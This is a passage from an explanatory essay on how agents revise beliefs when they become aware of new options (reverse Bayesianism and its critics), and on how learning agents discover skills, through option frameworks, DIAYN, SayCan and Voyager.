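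The argument relies mainly on two of the axioms. Under the first, discovering an act doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles with known odds. Under the second, it doesn't change how the agent ranks bets on the old states. Before the robot notices the bell, it is indifferent between a bet that yields 2 units of utility in the second row and one that yields 1 unit in the fourth, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 × 1. If it is still indifferent afterwards, it must still think the fourth row is twice as likely as the second. The same reasoning applies to any pair of rows.

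Discovering a new outcome has a different effect. Suppose the robot realises that the door might be electrified. There are now nine states for pushing and waiting, five of them new. If the new states get a total credence of 0.5, the credences in the old four fall to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, in the same proportions as before. Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism because the agent adds states and scales the rest down, whereas in ordinary learning it rules out states and scales the rest up.

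Their first axiom has some experimental support. Schipper (2025) reports in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that he and Ma tested in 2017 whether becoming aware of new outcomes changed people's attitudes to risk. They could not reject the hypothesis that it had no effect.

However, the theory doesn't tell an agent how likely a new option is to work, which is what the agent most needs to know when choosing. The table gives ringing a 0.9 chance of working, but the axioms would also allow 0.1, or a different chance in each row. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that they don't predict the probabilities of new events, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't tell an agent what to believe at the outset either. That is fair, but without those probabilities, noticing the bell doesn't yet give the robot a reason to ring it. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty,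 Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the range of permitted beliefs.

### Should the old beliefs stay the same?

Seeing the bell might also reasonably lower the robot's 0.3 credence that pushing the door would work, since people tend to fit bells to doors they keep locked. One can defend Karni and Vierø by dividing the discovery into two steps. The robot first becomes aware of ringing, which doesn't change the proportions between its old credences, and then learns that the door has a bell, which is ordinary evidence.

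In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give a case in which the second step is harder to find. You are wondering whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. Then it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so you now think a thriller is more likely than you did before. Nobody has told you anything about the cinema, but the new thought led you to connect two things you already believed. Steele and Stefánsson consider the two-step defence and reject it, because nothing would prompt the change of belief in the supposed second step.

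They allow that the rule may hold within Karni and Vierø's restricted model, but they reject some philosophers' proposal that rationality requires it whenever awareness grows.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem about which proportions to preserve. Suppose you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then you realize there could be a second tenant. If your credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" have to keep the same ratio, they must remain equal, so your credence that the singer is the second tenant must be zero.

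Steele and Stefánsson had suggested applying the rule only to pairs of propositions whose comparison the new possibility doesn't affect. That lets you give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the second tenant, which looks sensible. But Mahtani has another case with the same structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. The same treatment would permit 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge, which amounts to a 60% credence that a fair coin will land tails. Heads and tails should obviously stay equally likely here, and the lion should lose credence.

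Steele and Stefánsson did not design their restriction for mixed cases like these. Still, the two cases have the same logical form and need different answers, so a rule based only on form can't be right for both. Mahtani thinks the answer depends on attitudes you were already disposed to have towards the possibility you hadn't considered. For example, you would always have said that the picture on the coin made no difference to the odds. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes instead that we need a theory of how an agent's set of possibilities changes before we can say how its credences should change.

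Schipper questions whether an agent that has just found out its picture of the world was incomplete should trust the proportions in that picture. In his model, the agent has several candidate sets of credences and acts on the one it thinks most likely to be right. Suppose it gives candidate A a probability of 0.75 and candidate B 0.25. It then becomes aware of something new. A can be extended to cover it in four ways, each with a probability of 0.1875, while B has only one extension, with a probability of 0.25. The agent now acts on B's extension, so the proportions it uses change even though each extension preserved those of its original candidate. An agent that averaged the candidates would not have this problem, so the result applies mainly to agents that commit to a single best guess.

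A more cautious agent could allow from the start for things it hasn't thought of by including an entry such as "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. Many philosophers think a catch-all is too vague to have a credence, but de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this objection to orthodox Bayesianism fails. In practice, an agent can at least put "look for another option" on its list. Suppose waiting is worth 2 to the robot, a minute's search has a 0.3 chance of finding something worth 8, and searching reduces the total by 0.5. Searching is then worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.3, so the robot should search before it settles for waiting. This requires that the robot have some way of searching and an estimate of the 0.3, which would most plausibly come from how often earlier searches succeeded.

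### Skills

Programmers of learning agents usually shorten the search by letting the agent choose among skills, which are reusable courses of action built from basic outputs. Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the standard definition in 1999. A skill has three parts:

- the situations in which the agent can start it;
- a rule that selects a basic output in each situation while it is running;
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability of ending the skill in each situation.

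The robot can start the "ring the bell" skill whenever the bell is within reach. The skill's rule moves the arm towards the button and corrects the arm's path if it drifts. The skill stops when the bell sounds or after ten attempts.

If each skill lasts about five steps, a task of 20 steps takes four of them. Ten skills then give 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences, compared with 10²⁰ before. The robot can learn what usually follows from starting a skill, just as it learned what follows from a single signal. It may matter whether the robot can stop a skill halfway, as with any plan that depends on later choices. With this shorter search, the robot will never find a solution that its skills can't produce, unless it also keeps the basic outputs on its list.

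An engineer can write the skills by hand, but then the robot has only the options that occurred to the engineer. One way for it to find its own is to reward it for behaving in ways that an observer can tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues made this idea popular in 2018 with *Diversity Is All You Need*. Leaving aside a further reward for varied movement, it works like this:

1. The designer chooses a number of labels, say four. At first they mean nothing.
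2. The program draws a label z at random, and the robot acts for a while under a rule that takes the label as an input.
3. A second program, the discriminator, looks at each state s that the robot reaches and estimates the probability q(z | s) of each label.
4. The robot gets a reward of log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label, in this case 1/4.
5. Both programs learn from the result, the discriminator to guess better and the robot to earn more, and the process starts again.

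At first the labels don't affect what the robot does, so the discriminator can only give each one a probability of 1/4, and the reward is log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0. By chance, the robot may drift slightly to the left when it has label 1. Once the discriminator learns this and gives label 1 a probability of, say, 0.4 in states on the left, going left under label 1 earns log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.68. The robot therefore goes further left, which makes the label easier to guess. When the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 1.85, and it can't rise above 2. If the discriminator gives another label a probability of only 0.1 in those states, going left under that label earns about −1.32, so the robot learns to do something else under the other labels.

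On average, this reward is a lower bound on how much information the state gives about the label. It is similar to empowerment, but uses whole skills instead of single outputs. Simulated animals trained with this method learned to run forwards, run backwards and do somersaults without any reward for movement itself.

However, the reward doesn't depend on whether a skill is useful. If the discriminator can distinguish two spots on the doorstep, the robot can earn nearly the full 2 units by standing in four slightly different places, and it gains little by going further. Lying at the bottom of the stairs is also very easy to recognise. The designer chooses the number of labels, how long each skill runs and which sensor readings the discriminator receives. If those readings include only the robot's position, the discriminator can't distinguish ringing the bell from standing beside it. The designer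 can add the state of the bell to the readings, but that comes close to telling the robot that the bell matters.

Researchers have since tried many other ways of discovering skills, including learning them from recorded behaviour. In their 2025 survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov and colleagues found that it was still unclear what makes one set of skills better than another.

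### Letting a language model propose the options

A language model can suggest acts that the agent has never tried. If asked how to get through a closed door, it might list ringing, knocking, telephoning and going round to the back. Because it has learned from human writing, it tends to suggest things that people commonly do. This resembles cached value, except that the experience is other people's rather than the agent's. Some suggestions, such as knocking, could be new and useful to a robot, but it can't telephone if it has no telephone.

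In 2022, Ahn and colleagues dealt with this by separating the two judgments in a system called SayCan. They gave a robot a list of skills with descriptions such as "pick up the sponge". A language model estimated how helpful each skill would be for a request, and a second program, trained on the robot's own experience, estimated whether the skill would succeed from where the robot was. The robot multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest result. This helps prevent the robot from choosing actions it can't carry out, such as telephoning without a telephone, but the language model couldn't add new options because the list of skills was fixed.

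Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft, could add to its own list of options. The language model GPT-4 proposed a task, such as making a better tool, and wrote a short program to carry it out. If the program failed, GPT-4 read the error messages and tried again. When it judged that the task was complete, the system saved the program under a description of what it did. Later programs could combine saved ones, which gave Voyager skills it would have had no practical chance of finding by pressing keys at random.

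Voyager's designers had written the functions that these programs could call, including ones for mining a block and crafting an item, and the instructions for what kind of task GPT-4 should propose. If GPT-4 wrongly judged that a program had worked, the system would save the program, and the list would include an option the agent couldn't perform.
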